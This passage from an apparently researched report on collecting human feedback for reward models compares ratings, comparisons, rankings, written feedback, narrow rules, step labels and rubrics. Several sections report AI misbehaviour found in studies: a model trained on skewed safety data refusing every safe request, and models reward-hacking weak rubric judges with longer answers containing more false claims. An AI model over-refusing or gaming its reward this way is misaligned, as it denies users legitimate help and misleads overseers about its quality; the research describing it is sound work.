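Another contractor, who has worked for several AI companies, told Cox that they either choose at random or deliberately pick the worst response. If 5% of judges always picked the worse of two responses, about 5% of the labels would be wrong. The noise experiments described earlier suggest that a model can tolerate much more than that. Hidden AI use could do more harm at the same rate, because a chatbot's preferences, such as favoring its own style, bias every affected label in the same direction.

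## Should judges rate, compare, rank or explain?

A judge who can only pick the better of two responses cannot tell the developer how much better it is, or why. Developers ask judges for different amounts of detail. Anthropic's workers chose the better of two responses, InstructGPT's contractors ranked up to nine, and the contractors who now read ChatGPT conversations score each reply from 1 to 7 and write down their reasons.

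### One pair of responses in five formats

*HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) includes an example in its instructions for judges. The prompt asked for four actions that increase oxygen emission, listed with lower-case letters starting from D. Response 1 listed planting trees, growing algae, creating green spaces and keeping indoor plants, marked d to g. Response 2 used capital letters and claimed that respiration and exercise add oxygen, when they consume it. The table shows how a judge might judge these responses in each format. The ratings, and the two extra responses in the ranking, are invented.

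| Format | Answer | What it keeps | What it loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rating | Response 1 gets 5 out of 5, Response 2 gets 2 | How good each response is by itself | Small differences between responses with the same score |
| Pairwise comparison | Response 1 is better | The winner | The size of the gap, and whether either response is good |
| Comparison with strength | Response 1 is much better | The winner and the rough size of the gap | Whether either response is good |
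| Ranking of four | 1, then 3, then 4, then 2 | The order of all six pairs | The size of the gaps, and whether any response is good |
| Written feedback | Response 2 uses capitals and is wrong about respiration | The reasons | A number that a reward model can learn from directly |

Another weakness of ratings is that some judges are stricter than others. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, spell out one set of assumptions that leads to the Bradley–Terry formula: each response has a fixed value, each judge adds a personal bias to it, and the judge picks the response with the higher total. A strict judge who takes a point off everything gives lower ratings than a lenient colleague, but in a comparison the point comes off both responses, so the verdict does not change.

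For the same reason, comparisons cannot show that both responses are bad. One user asked what time it is in Singapore when it is 1pm in San Francisco, and the two responses were 8pm and 10pm. The right answer is 4am or 5am the next day, depending on daylight saving time. Judges making a plain comparison would have had to reward one of the wrong answers, so Wang and colleagues let their judges reject both.

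### What each format costs in time

In *Training Language Models with Language Feedback at Scale*, Scheurer, Campos and colleagues (2023) timed judges who read Reddit posts and evaluated summaries of them. Choosing the better of two summaries took 62 seconds on average. Writing feedback on the most important flaw in a summary took 183 seconds, and writing an ideal summary took 196. At these speeds, judges would produce about 5,850 comparisons, 1,970 pieces of written feedback or 1,840 summaries in 100 hours.

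The averages leave out tasks that took less than 20 seconds or more than seven minutes. The same judge did all three tasks for a post, so the later tasks may have been quicker because the judge already knew the post. Scheurer and colleagues did not time ratings or rankings. *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a survey, notes that rankings carry more information than comparisons but are harder for judges.

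Judges presumably spend much of the 62 seconds reading the post and the two summaries. If so, also asking them how much better the winner is should add only a few seconds, while asking for a written explanation adds minutes.

### How often ratings and comparisons contradict each other

Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023), in *Peering Through Preferences*, tested whether the two quickest formats lead to the same verdicts. Alpaca-7B, a small open model of the time, wrote five responses to each of about 5,200 instructions. Judges rated responses one at a time from 1 to 7. Separately, judges compared pairs of the same responses and could answer "equal". The researchers then turned the ratings into verdicts, so that a 5 and a 4 became a win for the first response and two 5s became a tie. The results for 500 pairs judged by people were:

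| | Comparison: equal | Comparison: Response 1 wins | Comparison: Response 2 wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ratings equal | 13.3% | 12.4% | 15.1% |
| Response 1 rated higher | 8.2% | 13.1% | 7.8% |
| Response 2 rated higher | 9.3% | 6.4% | 14.2% |

The two formats led to different verdicts on about 59% of the pairs. In most of these cases, one format produced a tie and the other a winner. The formats produced opposite winners on 14.2% of all pairs, which is about a third of the pairs where both produced a winner.

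The format may not be the main reason ratings and comparisons disagree. Bansal and colleagues also found that one judge's comparison matched the majority verdict of three others 62.7% of the time, counting half a match when only one of the two verdicts was "equal". Scored the same way, the ratings and comparisons in the table match 63% of the time, so changing the format altered the verdicts about as much as changing the judge did. Both figures are low, since answers drawn at random in the table's proportions would match about 56% of the time. All the responses came from one small model, and the researchers found that pairs with contradictory verdicts were closer in quality than the rest.

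Some contradictions did reflect the format. In one case, judges comparing two responses preferred the denser one and found the other dull. Judges rating them separately marked the dense one down heavily for being dense and for not following the instructions, and gave the dull one an average score.

Bansal and colleagues then trained one reward model on ratings and another on comparisons, both supplied by GPT-3.5 because human labels were too expensive to collect at that scale. Each reward model picked the best of 64 Alpaca responses to each of 553 new instructions, and people judged these picks against responses from DaVinci-003, a stronger OpenAI model. When people compared the responses, Alpaca won 33.9% of the time without selection, 39.2% with the ratings model and 45.1% with the comparisons model. When people rated responses one at a time, the improvements were similar, at 5.0 points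 with the ratings model and 4.3 with the comparisons model.

A developer who evaluated with comparisons would therefore have concluded that comparisons made better training data, while one who evaluated with ratings would have seen no real difference. With 553 instructions, each win rate has a standard error of about 2 points. The 0.7-point difference under ratings is well within that error, and the 5.9-point difference under comparisons is only about twice its own standard error.

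### Both formats from the same judges

Bansal and colleagues collected the two formats separately, but for HelpSteer2-Preference, Wang and colleagues collected both from the same people in one sitting. Judges hired through Scale AI rated two responses on a five-point scale for helpfulness and four other qualities. They then chose one of six verdicts, from "Response 1 is much better" to "Response 2 is much better", and explained their choice in writing. The researchers left out a tie option so that judges would look closely at small differences. Under the written rules, "slightly better" applied when the responses followed the instructions equally well and were equally correct, and "much better" applied when only one was correct.

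Three to five people judged each pair, and their weighted kappa was 0.489. Wang and colleagues kept the three most similar verdicts on each pair and dropped the 10% of pairs on which even those three were far apart, which raised kappa to 0.843. They also dropped the 22% of pairs whose average verdict rounded to zero, leaving 7,118 pairs with a kappa of 0.878. The entire rise came from discarding disagreement, not from judges becoming more consistent.

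The difference between two responses' helpfulness ratings had a correlation of 0.90 with the verdict on the pair. This is a far closer match than in Bansal's data, probably because the same person gave the ratings and the verdict within minutes, with both responses in view. But when the two ratings were equal, the final verdict still favored one response 45.5% of the time. A five-point scale is too coarse to record some of the differences that judges notice.

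Wang and colleagues used these data to train reward models based on Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, a 70-billion-parameter open model. Ratings call for a regression loss, which penalises the squared distance between the predicted score and the judge's rating $s$. Comparisons use the Bradley–Terry loss on the score gap $\Delta$ between the preferred and the rejected response, and there are two ways to add the strength of preference $m$ (1 for slightly better, 2 for better, 3 for much better):

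$$L_{\text{rating}} = (r-s)^2 \qquad L_{\text{plain}} = -\log\sigma(\Delta) \qquad L_{\text{margin}} = -\log\sigma(\Delta - m) \qquad L_{\text{scaled}} = -m\log\sigma(\Delta)$$

Suppose a judge called one response much better and the reward model scores it 2 points higher. The plain loss is 0.13. The margin loss is 1.31, because the target gap for "much better" is 3 points, 1 more than the actual gap. The scaled loss is 0.38, the same as if the pair appeared in the data three times.

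| What the reward model learned from | RewardBench score |
|---|---|
| Ratings of all five qualities | 92.4 |
| Ratings of helpfulness only | 93.0 |
| Comparisons, plain loss | 91.5 |
| Comparisons, margin loss | 91.5 |
| Comparisons, scaled loss | 92.7 |
| Helpfulness ratings, then comparisons with scaled loss | 93.7 |
| The same, plus extrapolation | 94.1 |

Ratings beat plain comparisons by 1.5 points, but most of that lead disappeared when the comparison loss made good use of how strongly judges preferred one response. A margin loss gained nothing from the same information. Wang and colleagues conclude that the format matters little as long as the loss uses everything the judges recorded. Training on one format and then the other scored 93.7. The top score of 94.1 also relied on moving the model's weights further in the direction the second round of training had moved them, a step unrelated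 to judges.

These gaps are small. RewardBench has 2,985 questions, so a score near 93 has a standard error of about half a point. Wang and colleagues also tested several saved versions of each model on RewardBench and reported the highest score, which makes small differences less trustworthy. The ratings also covered near-tied pairs that the comparisons left out, so the data were not quite equal.

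The differences between the losses nearly disappeared in the finished models. Wang and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct on the comparisons with DPO versions of the plain, margin and scaled losses. The resulting models scored 52.8, 52.6 and 52.9 on Arena Hard, below the starting model's 55.7. Reinforcement learning with the reward model that scored 94.1 did better, reaching 58.6 with PPO and 85.0 with REINFORCE, a simpler algorithm. AI judges scored these tests, and the REINFORCE model's responses were 27% longer than the starting model's.

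### What has replaced these scores

The score of 94.1 topped more than 140 reward models in October 2024, but it no longer means much. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (2026) lists a reward model with only 8 billion parameters at 93.6. Part of the old test also measured agreement with GPT-4. Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B, a rival reward model, was at most 2.2 points ahead of Nvidia's best on a group of hard chat questions with human answers, but 10.8 to 19.2 points ahead where GPT-4 had supplied the answers.

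Malik and colleagues report that the same Skywork model scored 75.8 on the harder RewardBench 2, down from 93.8 on the original. Wang and colleagues again collected comparisons for the successor dataset, HelpSteer3-Preference, and their reward models beat the best earlier results on RM-Bench and JudgeBench by about 10 points. Nobody has published a matched test of ratings against comparisons on these newer benchmarks, so the 2024 experiment remains the best direct evidence, though its scores are out of date.

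### Does it matter which response comes first?

In HelpSteer2-Preference, judges preferred the second response in 41.6% of verdicts and the first in 36.5%. Judges may favor whatever they read last. Wang and colleagues do not know whether the order was balanced, so stronger models may instead have written more of the second responses. Helpfulness ratings leaned the same way, with the second response rated higher in 39.3% of pairs and the first in 33.9%, but the judges had seen the responses in the same order, so the ratings do not show which explanation is right.

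If the order of the responses caused the whole lean, about 3 in every 100 decisive verdicts would have gone to the wrong response. A model can tolerate that much random error, and shuffling the order for every pair makes the error random. But if one model's responses always appear second, the order gives that model a steady advantage.

AI judges can be far more sensitive to order than people, and Wang and colleagues cite earlier measurements of this sensitivity of 25% to 75% for GPT-4 and Claude. To account for it, Bansal and colleagues showed GPT-3.5 every pair in both orders and recorded a tie if its verdict changed. GPT-3.5 tied 47% of pairs, compared with 31% for people, partly because its verdicts changed with the order.

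### What written feedback adds

Wang and colleagues found that training a reward model to explain its choice worked less well than training it only to name the winner. The explaining models wrote a comparison of two responses in the style of the judges' explanations, then named the winner. The best version that wrote out the full explanation scored 88.1 on RewardBench, while a model trained in the same way to name only the winner scored 90.0. Using up to three explanations per pair instead of one raised the score from 86.1 to 88.1, so more variety in the reasons helped. Wang and colleagues suspect that a model works out why a response is better more effectively by itself than from people's explanations, but they had only about 6,600 examples and had given judges little guidance on how to write explanations.

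People's explanations may also leave out what influenced their choices. When an AI model classified the explanations, 77.5% discussed helpfulness and 61.4% correctness, while only 1.4% mentioned whether a response matched the user's views or style. Wang and colleagues take this as a sign that their instructions kept judges focused on substance. But a judge who likes being agreed with is unlikely to give that as a reason, and in Anthropic's data, agreement with the user's beliefs was among the best predictors of which responses people chose.

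Scheurer and colleagues instead used written feedback to improve responses. A judge named the main flaw in a summary, a large GPT-3 model wrote five new versions based on that criticism, and a model chose the version that best addressed it. The researchers then trained GPT-3 to imitate the chosen versions. With 5,000 examples, the trained model's summaries beat human-written ones 31.3% of the time, compared with 28.9% after training on those human summaries and 22.5% for the model that wrote the original drafts.

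Only part of this gain came from the judges' comments. When the model revised its summaries with no feedback, the new versions beat the originals 59.4% of the time. Feedback raised this to 63.9%, and choosing the best of five revisions raised it to 69.1%.

Comparisons gave better results than written comments and took less of the judges' time. When a reward model trained on the same judges' comparisons picked the best of 64 summaries, its picks beat the summaries from every kind of training on written examples. At the measured speeds, 5,000 comparisons take about 85 hours and 5,000 written comments about 253. Picking this way needs more computing, though, because the model must write 64 summaries for each one a user sees. Combining comparisons with written comments gave summaries that people preferred to human-written ones 50.8% of the time, so the comments contained something the comparisons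 lacked.

In these older experiments, only the largest GPT-3 models could follow the feedback. Current models follow corrections far better, which should make written comments more useful, but they also find more flaws without help. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) uses human critiques for a process reward, which grades a model's reasoning as well as its verdict.

### Picking the best of several

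A judge who ranks several responses answers more than one question. The Plackett–Luce model extends the Bradley–Terry formula to this case by treating a ranking as a series of choices, first the best of all the responses, then the best of those left, and so on:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \succ \dots \succ y_K) = \prod_{i=1}^{K} \frac{e^{r(x,y_i)}}{\sum_{j=i}^{K} e^{r(x,y_j)}}$$

If three responses have scores of 2, 1 and 0, there is a 67% chance that the judge picks the first as best and then a 73% chance that the judge picks the second over the third, so the full order has a 49% chance. A developer can also ask only for the best response, or for the best two in order.

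Tang and Feng (2025), in *Beyond Pairwise*, measured the effect of these extra answers. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on sets of up to five responses to each prompt. They also tried a formula that uses only the responses' ranks, with the chance of picking a response falling by a constant factor at each lower rank. A reward model supplied all the judgments, and an AI judge scored the results.

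| Choice formula | Judgments | Win rate on held-out prompts | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval, adjusted for length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry (DPO) | Pairs | 62.4% | 32.6% | 41.2% |
| Bradley–Terry (DPO) | All pairs implied by the best two | 52.0% | 29.6% | 33.0% |
| Plackett–Luce | Best of five | 64.6% | 35.6% | 41.3% |
| Plackett–Luce | Best two of five, in order | 64.0% | 35.8% | 40.1% |
| Rank-based | Pairs | 66.3% | 36.5% | 39.3% |
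| Rank-based | Best of five | 67.6% | 36.3% | 39.2% |
| Rank-based | Best two of five, in order | 68.9% | 37.2% | 42.0% |

On held-out prompts, the best method beat ordinary DPO by 6.5 points. Of that gain, 3.9 points came from changing the formula while still using pairs, and 2.6 came from the richer judgments. After adjusting for length, the lead on AlpacaEval is under a point, so longer answers may explain part of the gain elsewhere. Splitting a ranking into all its pairs, as OpenAI did for InstructGPT's reward model, did worse in this DPO experiment than ordinary pairs. Asking for a third and fourth place brought no clear benefit. Tang and Feng suggest that the lower places are harder to order and so add noise. Human judges might struggle with them more than the reward model did.

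Another approach, best-of-N data, asks only for the winner among N responses and then pairs it with a random loser or the worst one. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data*, worked out how the choice of N affects a reward model. In the simplest version, where the rejected response is drawn independently, the score gap the model should learn between two responses is approximately

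$$r(x,y) - r(x,y') \approx N \log\frac{F(y)}{F(y')}$$

where $F(y)$ is the share of the language model's responses that are no better than $y$. For a response better than 90% of the others and one better than 50%, each extra candidate widens the gap by about 0.59. Wide gaps are easier to learn from few examples. But as N grows, the winners all come from the top of the range, and the reward model sees few comparisons between middling responses.

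Pukdee and colleagues recommend having the language model write many responses per prompt (a large N) when human labels are scarce. In a test on real prompts, 2,048 pairs with N = 16 gave the same accuracy as 8,192 ordinary pairs with N = 2, though the model had to write twice as many responses. But in a simulation with 131,072 pairs, N = 2 beat N = 8 by up to 10 points.

That advice can be misleading, because choosing the best of 16 responses takes much more work than comparing two. Pukdee and colleagues say that finding the winner takes $\log_2 N$ comparisons, or four for 16 responses, but four is the number of rounds in a knockout tournament. Each comparison eliminates one response, so finding the best of 16 takes 15 comparisons. The 2,048 labels would then need 30,720 comparisons, nearly four times as many as the 8,192 ordinary pairs. The method saves judges' time only if they can spot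 a winner quickly, as they may with images. In this experiment too, a reward model supplied the labels.

On safety questions, accuracy rose when the researchers increased the share of poor responses among the candidates and fell when they increased the share of excellent ones. A reward model that must separate harmful answers from acceptable ones learns little from choosing between two excellent answers.

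### When the format matters

Sun and colleagues argue that a reward model only has to put responses in the right order, so any format that reveals the order should work. This would explain why ratings and comparisons with strength scored within 0.3 points of each other on RewardBench, which tests only order. The argument holds when a developer uses the reward model to pick the best of several responses. But in reinforcement learning with a KL penalty, the ideal model multiplies each response's original probability by a factor proportional to $e^{r/\beta}$. With $\beta = 1$, a reward gap of 1 multiplies the odds of the better response over the worse one by 2.7, and a gap of 2 multiplies them by 7.4. The size of the gap therefore affects the finished model, including when best-of-N data exaggerates it.

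Ratings also help when a developer needs to know whether a response is good enough, for example to choose examples for the imitation stage of training. Their meanings are fixed, so the developer can keep every response rated above a threshold. Bradley–Terry scores have no fixed scale, and the scores from Nvidia's best model ranged from −33.5 to 2.7 on RewardBench.

Converting one format into another also loses information. In Bansal's data, 41% of the rated pairs were ties and would have produced no training pair. Wang and colleagues got comparatively poor results when they turned ratings into comparisons, and Ali and colleagues found smaller gains in their toxicity experiment after merging a five-point scale into fewer categories. Developers should therefore collect judgments in the format the training method will use, and check the finished model in a different format so that the test does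 not share the quirks of the training data.

The choice depends mostly on how much a developer learns per minute of a judge's time. Asking judges how much better one response is than another takes little extra time, and it helped when the training loss used that information well. *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026) notes the same advantage for graded comparisons in reward learning beyond chatbots. Asking for the best two of a few responses may help a little more, though nobody has measured how long this takes. Written reasons take about three times as long as a comparison, so they make most sense on a sample of pairs, where the developer can read them to find unclear instructions or careless judges.

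## Should judges give one overall verdict or answer narrower questions?

Suppose a user asks whether two medicines are safe to take together. One reply says firmly, in tidy paragraphs, that they are. The other correctly warns that they can interact but is unsure how serious the effect is. A judge notices the difference in tone within seconds, while checking the interaction may take several minutes. If the only question is "which is better?", a judge in a hurry can answer it from tone alone, and the record won't include the reason for the choice.

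A developer can ask judges about each quality separately, for example whether a reply contains a false statement, instead of asking for one overall verdict. That makes a missing check easier to notice, but judges' answers to narrow questions have biases too.

### What an overall score misses

Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, showed the same 900 texts to two groups of crowdworkers. The texts were news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides, most of them written by models. One group rated overall quality from 1 to 5, using whatever criteria they thought important. The other group marked which of ten kinds of error each text contained. The researchers then estimated how much each kind of error lowered the overall score. Refusing a reasonable request lowered it most. Factual errors, and errors that misrepresented the information in the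 request, lowered it much less. Four kinds of error had no measurable effect, but these appeared in fewer than 1% of texts.

The researchers also included some responses that had been written for a different prompt. The mismatch makes a response irrelevant but doesn't change whether its facts are true. Workers still marked these responses as containing more factual errors and more self-contradictions. Hosking and colleagues suspect that people form a general impression first and then answer the specific questions to match it.

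In a second experiment, hidden instructions made the models write either assertively or cautiously. The researchers checked 300 examples for each kind of error and compared their answers with the crowdworkers'. The workers missed factual errors overall, and missed more in assertive text and fewer in cautious text. Asking about facts separately therefore does not remove the effect of tone.

Assertiveness and rated overall quality had a correlation of 0.68, which may only mean that better answers sound more assertive. There is weak evidence that RLHF makes models sound more assertive without making their answers better. Llama 2, which was trained with RLHF, sounded more assertive than Cohere's Command models at the same rated quality, but the models differed in many other ways.

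### How much judges favour length

*Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) reviews research showing that longer responses win more often than shorter ones in preference datasets. This preference is sometimes slight. In the data that *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) analysed, chosen responses averaged 956 characters and rejected ones 940. Even a slight preference can matter, because writing more is one of the easiest ways for a model to raise its score.

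Two methods of correcting for length covered in *Reward Bias Substitution* made reward models less accurate overall and more than doubled their failures on prompts where judges preferred the longer answer. *One Bias After Another* (2026) found that an older reward model rewarded wordiness, while some newer ones overcorrected and penalised it.

In medicine, the preferred answer can be the less safe one. *Preferred, Not Safer* (2026) found that winning responses in pairwise comparisons were longer, and that responses with higher preference scores tended to do worse on safety-critical criteria. Narrower criteria do not remove the advantage of length, at least when AI models are the judges. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), doubling the length of a medical answer was associated with a rise of 1.3 places in its ranking and a higher score on a list of specific criteria. Part of this advantage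 may be fair, since a longer answer can cover more.

### One rule at a time

DeepMind tried narrower questions on a large scale for Sparrow, a 70-billion-parameter chatbot that could search the web. *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* (Glaese, McAleese and colleagues, 2022) lists 23 short rules for the model, such as "Do not make statements which are threatening". Judges did two jobs. In one, they chose the best of several replies. In the other, they saw a single rule, tried to make the model break it, and recorded whether it had. The researchers trained reward models on each kind of judgment and added the two rewards together during reinforcement learning.

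To test whether specific rules helped, the researchers collected 1,078 conversations with the untrained model. Participants tried to provoke a breach of one specific rule in half of the conversations and anything harmful in the other half. Other judges then rated every conversation against all the rules. Their agreement, corrected for chance, was 0.53 when the researchers combined the judges' answers about specific rules and 0.37 when they asked only whether the model had said something harmful.

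The specific rules also made the labels more useful for training. A classifier given the text of each rule ranked a violation above an acceptable conversation 85% of the time, compared with 77% for one that learned only "safe" or "unsafe" from the same labels. With half the data, the first classifier still reached 81%.

The finished Sparrow broke the targeted rule in 8% of conversations where people tried to make it do so. It did not get better at following the rules about stereotypes, insults, microaggressions, or medical and legal advice. The researchers had collected less data on these, partly to protect judges from distressing material. Also, many of the judges who chose the best reply had never worked with the rules, so they may have rewarded replies that broke them.

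Judging each rule separately takes more of the judges' time. Glaese and colleagues asked each judge about at most five rules per conversation to avoid fatigue, so checking one conversation against all 23 rules would take at least five judges.

### How instructions shape refusals

Rules only help if judges read them in the same way. *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (Mu, Helyar et al., 2024) reports that when instructions at OpenAI left gaps, some judges ranking replies to users who mentioned self-harm preferred those that gave a US suicide hotline number. That number doesn't help users in other countries.

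A second gap had a much larger effect. OpenAI told judges to collect varied responses to each prompt, but did not say how often a safe request should come with an example of a needless refusal. Only a third of the safe requests had one. The reward model's training data therefore had too few comparisons in which a helpful answer was preferred to a refusal, and the model scored the two almost equally. Safety comparisons made up only 1% of that data, yet the finished model refused every safe request in the test set and had a "perfect" safety score. The researchers discovered the problem only after reinforcement learning. They then added refusals to the data by hand as examples of bad answers and retrained the model.

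They then tried replacing these judgments with a rule-based reward. They split OpenAI's policy into yes-or-no statements, such as whether a reply contains a short apology or judgmental language. A language model estimated the probability $\phi_i$ that each statement was true of a reply, and the total reward was

$$R_{\text{total}} = R_{\text{helpful}} + \sum_i w_i\,\phi_i$$

Here $R_{\text{helpful}}$ comes from a reward model trained on human judgments of helpfulness alone. The researchers chose the weights $w_i$ so that replies which followed the policy scored highest. They needed only 518 hand-labelled replies, which they used to refine the instructions to the grading model. Members of the research team then compared the finished models without knowing which was which:

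| Trained on | Replies free of unsafe content | Safe requests answered |
|---|---|---|
| Human judgments of helpfulness | 93.6% | 98.1% |
| The same, plus human safety judgments | 100.0% | 84.7% |
| Helpfulness judgments, plus rule-based rewards | 97.3% | 97.0% |

The model trained on the corrected human safety judgments still refused about one safe request in seven. The rule-based version used narrower questions and also replaced people with an AI judge, and the table doesn't separate how much of the gain came from each change.

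### Whose standard the question asks for

The wording of a question also indicates whose standard judges should apply. If a reply jokes about a religion, a developer could ask "Do you find this offensive?", "Does this break our policy?" or "Would most people in your country find this offensive?" A judge who enjoys the joke might honestly answer no, yes and yes. The first wording resembles the overall rating in the study by Hosking and colleagues, and the second is close to what OpenAI asked of its safety judges. The third uses the judge's answer as what Coyne calls evidence about a community's views.

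Some questions name no standard. Mu and colleagues give the example of "choose the response that is less harmful", a principle from constitutional AI, Anthropic's method of having a model judge responses against written principles. A judge given only that instruction has to decide what counts as harm. None of these studies gave all three wordings to the same judges, so they don't show how much the choice of wording changes a model. But if a dataset mixes the wordings, two careful judges can disagree because they answered different questions, and a quality check may wrongly flag this as carelessness.

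### Marking where the error is

An overall verdict on a long answer does not show which sentence was wrong. In *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training*, Wu, Hu and colleagues (2023) asked judges to identify three kinds of error in answers based on supplied passages: irrelevant, repetitive or incoherent text; false or unsupported facts; and missing information. The researchers trained a reward model for each kind. During reinforcement learning, the first model gave a reward of +1 or −1 for each part of a sentence, the second gave +1 or −1 for each sentence, and the third scored the whole answer.

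The same workers also compared four answers to each question in pairs, so that the researchers could train a standard reward model as a baseline. Detailed marking and comparing each took about six minutes per question, since comparing meant reading four long answers.

The reward model for missing information predicted the better of two answers 70.9% of the time, compared with 57.2% for the one trained on overall preferences. On 200 test questions, the model trained on detailed feedback made fewer of both kinds of marked error than the model trained on preferences. Its answers were more complete in 19.5% of cases and less complete in 9.5%. Judges' overall verdicts favoured it on 61 questions (30.5%) and the preference-trained model on 49 (24.5%), with the rest tied. Chance could easily produce a gap of that size.

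Separate rewards also let the developer decide how to trade one quality against another. Raising the weight on relevance from 0.2 to 0.4 shortened answers by about a third and made them less complete. When judges give one overall verdict, each makes this trade-off privately and may make it differently.

### Judging each step of the reasoning

A solution to a mathematics problem can reach the right answer through wrong reasoning. OpenAI's Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023), in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, had people label each step of a solution as correct, incorrect or ambiguous, stopping at the first mistake. The judges labelled 800,000 steps in 75,000 solutions written by a version of GPT-4. A reward model learned to predict the probability $p_i$ that each step is correct, and it scored a solution by multiplying them:

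$$\text{score} = p_1 \times p_2 \times \dots \times p_n$$

A ten-step solution in which every step has a probability of 0.95 scores 0.60 when the probabilities are multiplied. If one step drops to 0.10, the score falls to 0.06, and that step's low probability shows where the problem is.

The researchers compared this with a reward model that had learned only whether each solution's final answer was right. Both chose the best of 100 solutions to problems from recent exams:

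| Exam | Problems | Trained on final answers | Trained on steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| AP Calculus | 45 | 68.9% | 86.7% |
| AP Chemistry | 60 | 68.9% | 80.0% |
| AP Physics | 45 | 77.8% | 86.7% |
| AMC competitions | 84 | 49.1% | 53.2% |
| All | 234 | 63.8% | 72.9% |

The two reward models learned from different solutions, so Lightman and colleagues ran a smaller experiment that compared step labels and final-answer labels on the same solutions. Step labels produced better reward models at every amount of data, although the labels came from the large reward model instead of human judges. Showing judges wrong solutions that looked convincing made each label about 2.6 times as useful. The researchers didn't use the reward models to train the model that wrote the solutions, so their results are about picking good answers rather than learning to produce them.

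Later work found problems with training a model directly on step scores. *VeriGate* (2026) warns that the model can learn to exploit the reward model's errors without reasoning any better. *Step-Wise Formal Verification for LLM-Based Mathematical Problem Solving* (2025) cites evidence that step-scoring reward models usually fail on problems harder than those they were trained on.

Human step labels are also expensive. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) avoids them by rewarding a checking model only for correctly predicting whether a solution succeeds. The training also made the model better at spotting faulty steps. Other work extends step-by-step checking beyond mathematics, such as *BioPRM* (2026), which applies it to laboratory instructions.

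### Checklists written for each prompt

Newer pipelines often give an AI judge a rubric, which is a list of criteria for each prompt. In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) had AI models write 7 to 20 criteria for each medical or scientific question, based on a reference answer. Each criterion is essential (weight 1.0), important (0.7), optional (0.3) or a pitfall to avoid (0.9). In the simplest version, the reward is the share of the total weight that a response earns.

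For the question about two medicines, a rubric might have four criteria: the response says that they interact (essential), advises asking a pharmacist (important), gives brand names (optional) and does not recommend a higher dose (pitfall). A response that meets every criterion except advising the user to ask a pharmacist earns 2.2 of the 2.9 possible points, a reward of 0.76. If it also invents a side effect, the reward is still 0.76, because no criterion covers side effects.

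The researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter model with different rewards and tested it on 1,000 medical conversations from HealthBench, a benchmark that scores answers with criteria written by physicians.

| What the AI judge received | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Only the response, to rate from 1 to 10 | 23.9% |
| The response and a reference answer | 31.7% |
| A rubric written by AI without a reference answer | 32.0% |
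| A rubric written by people | 34.8% |
| A rubric written by AI from a reference answer | 35.9% |

In all three rubric versions, the judge read the whole list and gave a single rating from 1 to 10. In the main experiments, this worked better overall than adding up the weights of the criteria a response met. A fixed list of generic criteria, such as whether a response is concise, did worse than lists written for each prompt. HealthBench uses rubrics, so it favours a model trained on them. The gain on multiple-choice science questions was smaller, 7% in relative terms, but it is better evidence that the model learned something more general.

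### What happens when the list is incomplete

A list of specific rules can't cover every harm. When Sparrow's testers looked for any kind of harm, they found one that none of the specific harm rules covered in at least 19 of 566 conversations. Some harms also appear only across many replies, so a model can become more biased without any single reply breaking a rule. Sparrow's rules banned stereotypes, but training raised its bias score from 0.06 to 0.10 on a test of how models link pronouns to occupations, where 0 is balanced and 1 means always choosing the stereotype.

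Wu and colleagues removed their reward models one at a time to measure the effect of each missing criterion. Removing the relevance reward made answers about three quarters longer, with long stretches copied from the source. Without the factual accuracy reward, the model gave short answers and invented facts.

The clearest case involves rubrics. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, 2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model on medical and science questions, with either a weak or a strong AI judge checking its responses against the criteria. Three leading models checked the judges' work. With the weak judge, the reward rose throughout training while the three checkers' scores levelled off. By the end, all three rejected 65% of the newly credited medical criteria, up from 39% at the start. With the strong judge, the share stayed between 15%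 and 21%. The weak judge typically gave undeserved credit when a response met half of a two-part criterion, or mentioned the right topic without making the required claim.

A better judge did not fix the problem with the rubric itself. After training with the strong judge, the three checkers compared the medical model's answers with those of the untrained model. They preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when they had the rubric, but preferred the untrained model on 78.4% when they didn't. On a seven-point scale, the trained model's answers were 1.07 points more complete, but 0.85 points less accurate and 2.91 points less concise.

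About 90% of the rubrics' weight rewarded including something, and less than 9% rewarded correctness or leaving something out, probably because it is easier to list what an answer should contain than every way it could go wrong. Training made answers longer and raised the number of false claims in them. Mahmoud and colleagues note that this is a correlation and that they ran each set-up only once. The checkers were all AI models, so the experiment does not show which answers doctors would have preferred. But the same pattern appeared on HealthBench, which casts some doubt on the gains that Gunjal and colleagues measured there.

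Researchers have since proposed several remedies:

- *Rubric Dropout* (2026) leaves out criteria at random during training, so that the model cannot tailor its answers to a fixed list.
- *MetaRubric* (2026) revises the criteria in response to the answers the model writes.
- *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) groups related criteria so that an answer must meet them together.

Developers can also combine the list with other methods. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) describes an experiment in which rubrics for open questions, combined with automatic checks for questions with a known answer, beat either method alone. Sparrow and OpenAI's rule-based rewards both combined rules with a reward model trained on people's overall preferences. The reversal that Mahmoud and colleagues found appeared only when judges compared the answers without the rubric, which is another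 reason to test a finished model in a different format from its training data, whatever format that was.

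## How should conflicting judgments be combined?

Judges often give different answers to the same question. InstructGPT's contractors disagreed on more than a quarter of their comparisons. A reward model gives each response a single score, so the conflicting answers must be combined into one number. Developers often leave this to the training loss, which combines the answers by a rule that can determine which response gets the higher score, but which they may never have examined.

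### Seven rules for one disagreement

Suppose 100 judges rank three responses to the same prompt. From best to worst, 55 judges rank them A, B, C and the other 45 rank them B, C, A. If the developer asks for ratings, each judge gives 5 to their first choice, 4 to their second and 1 to their last.

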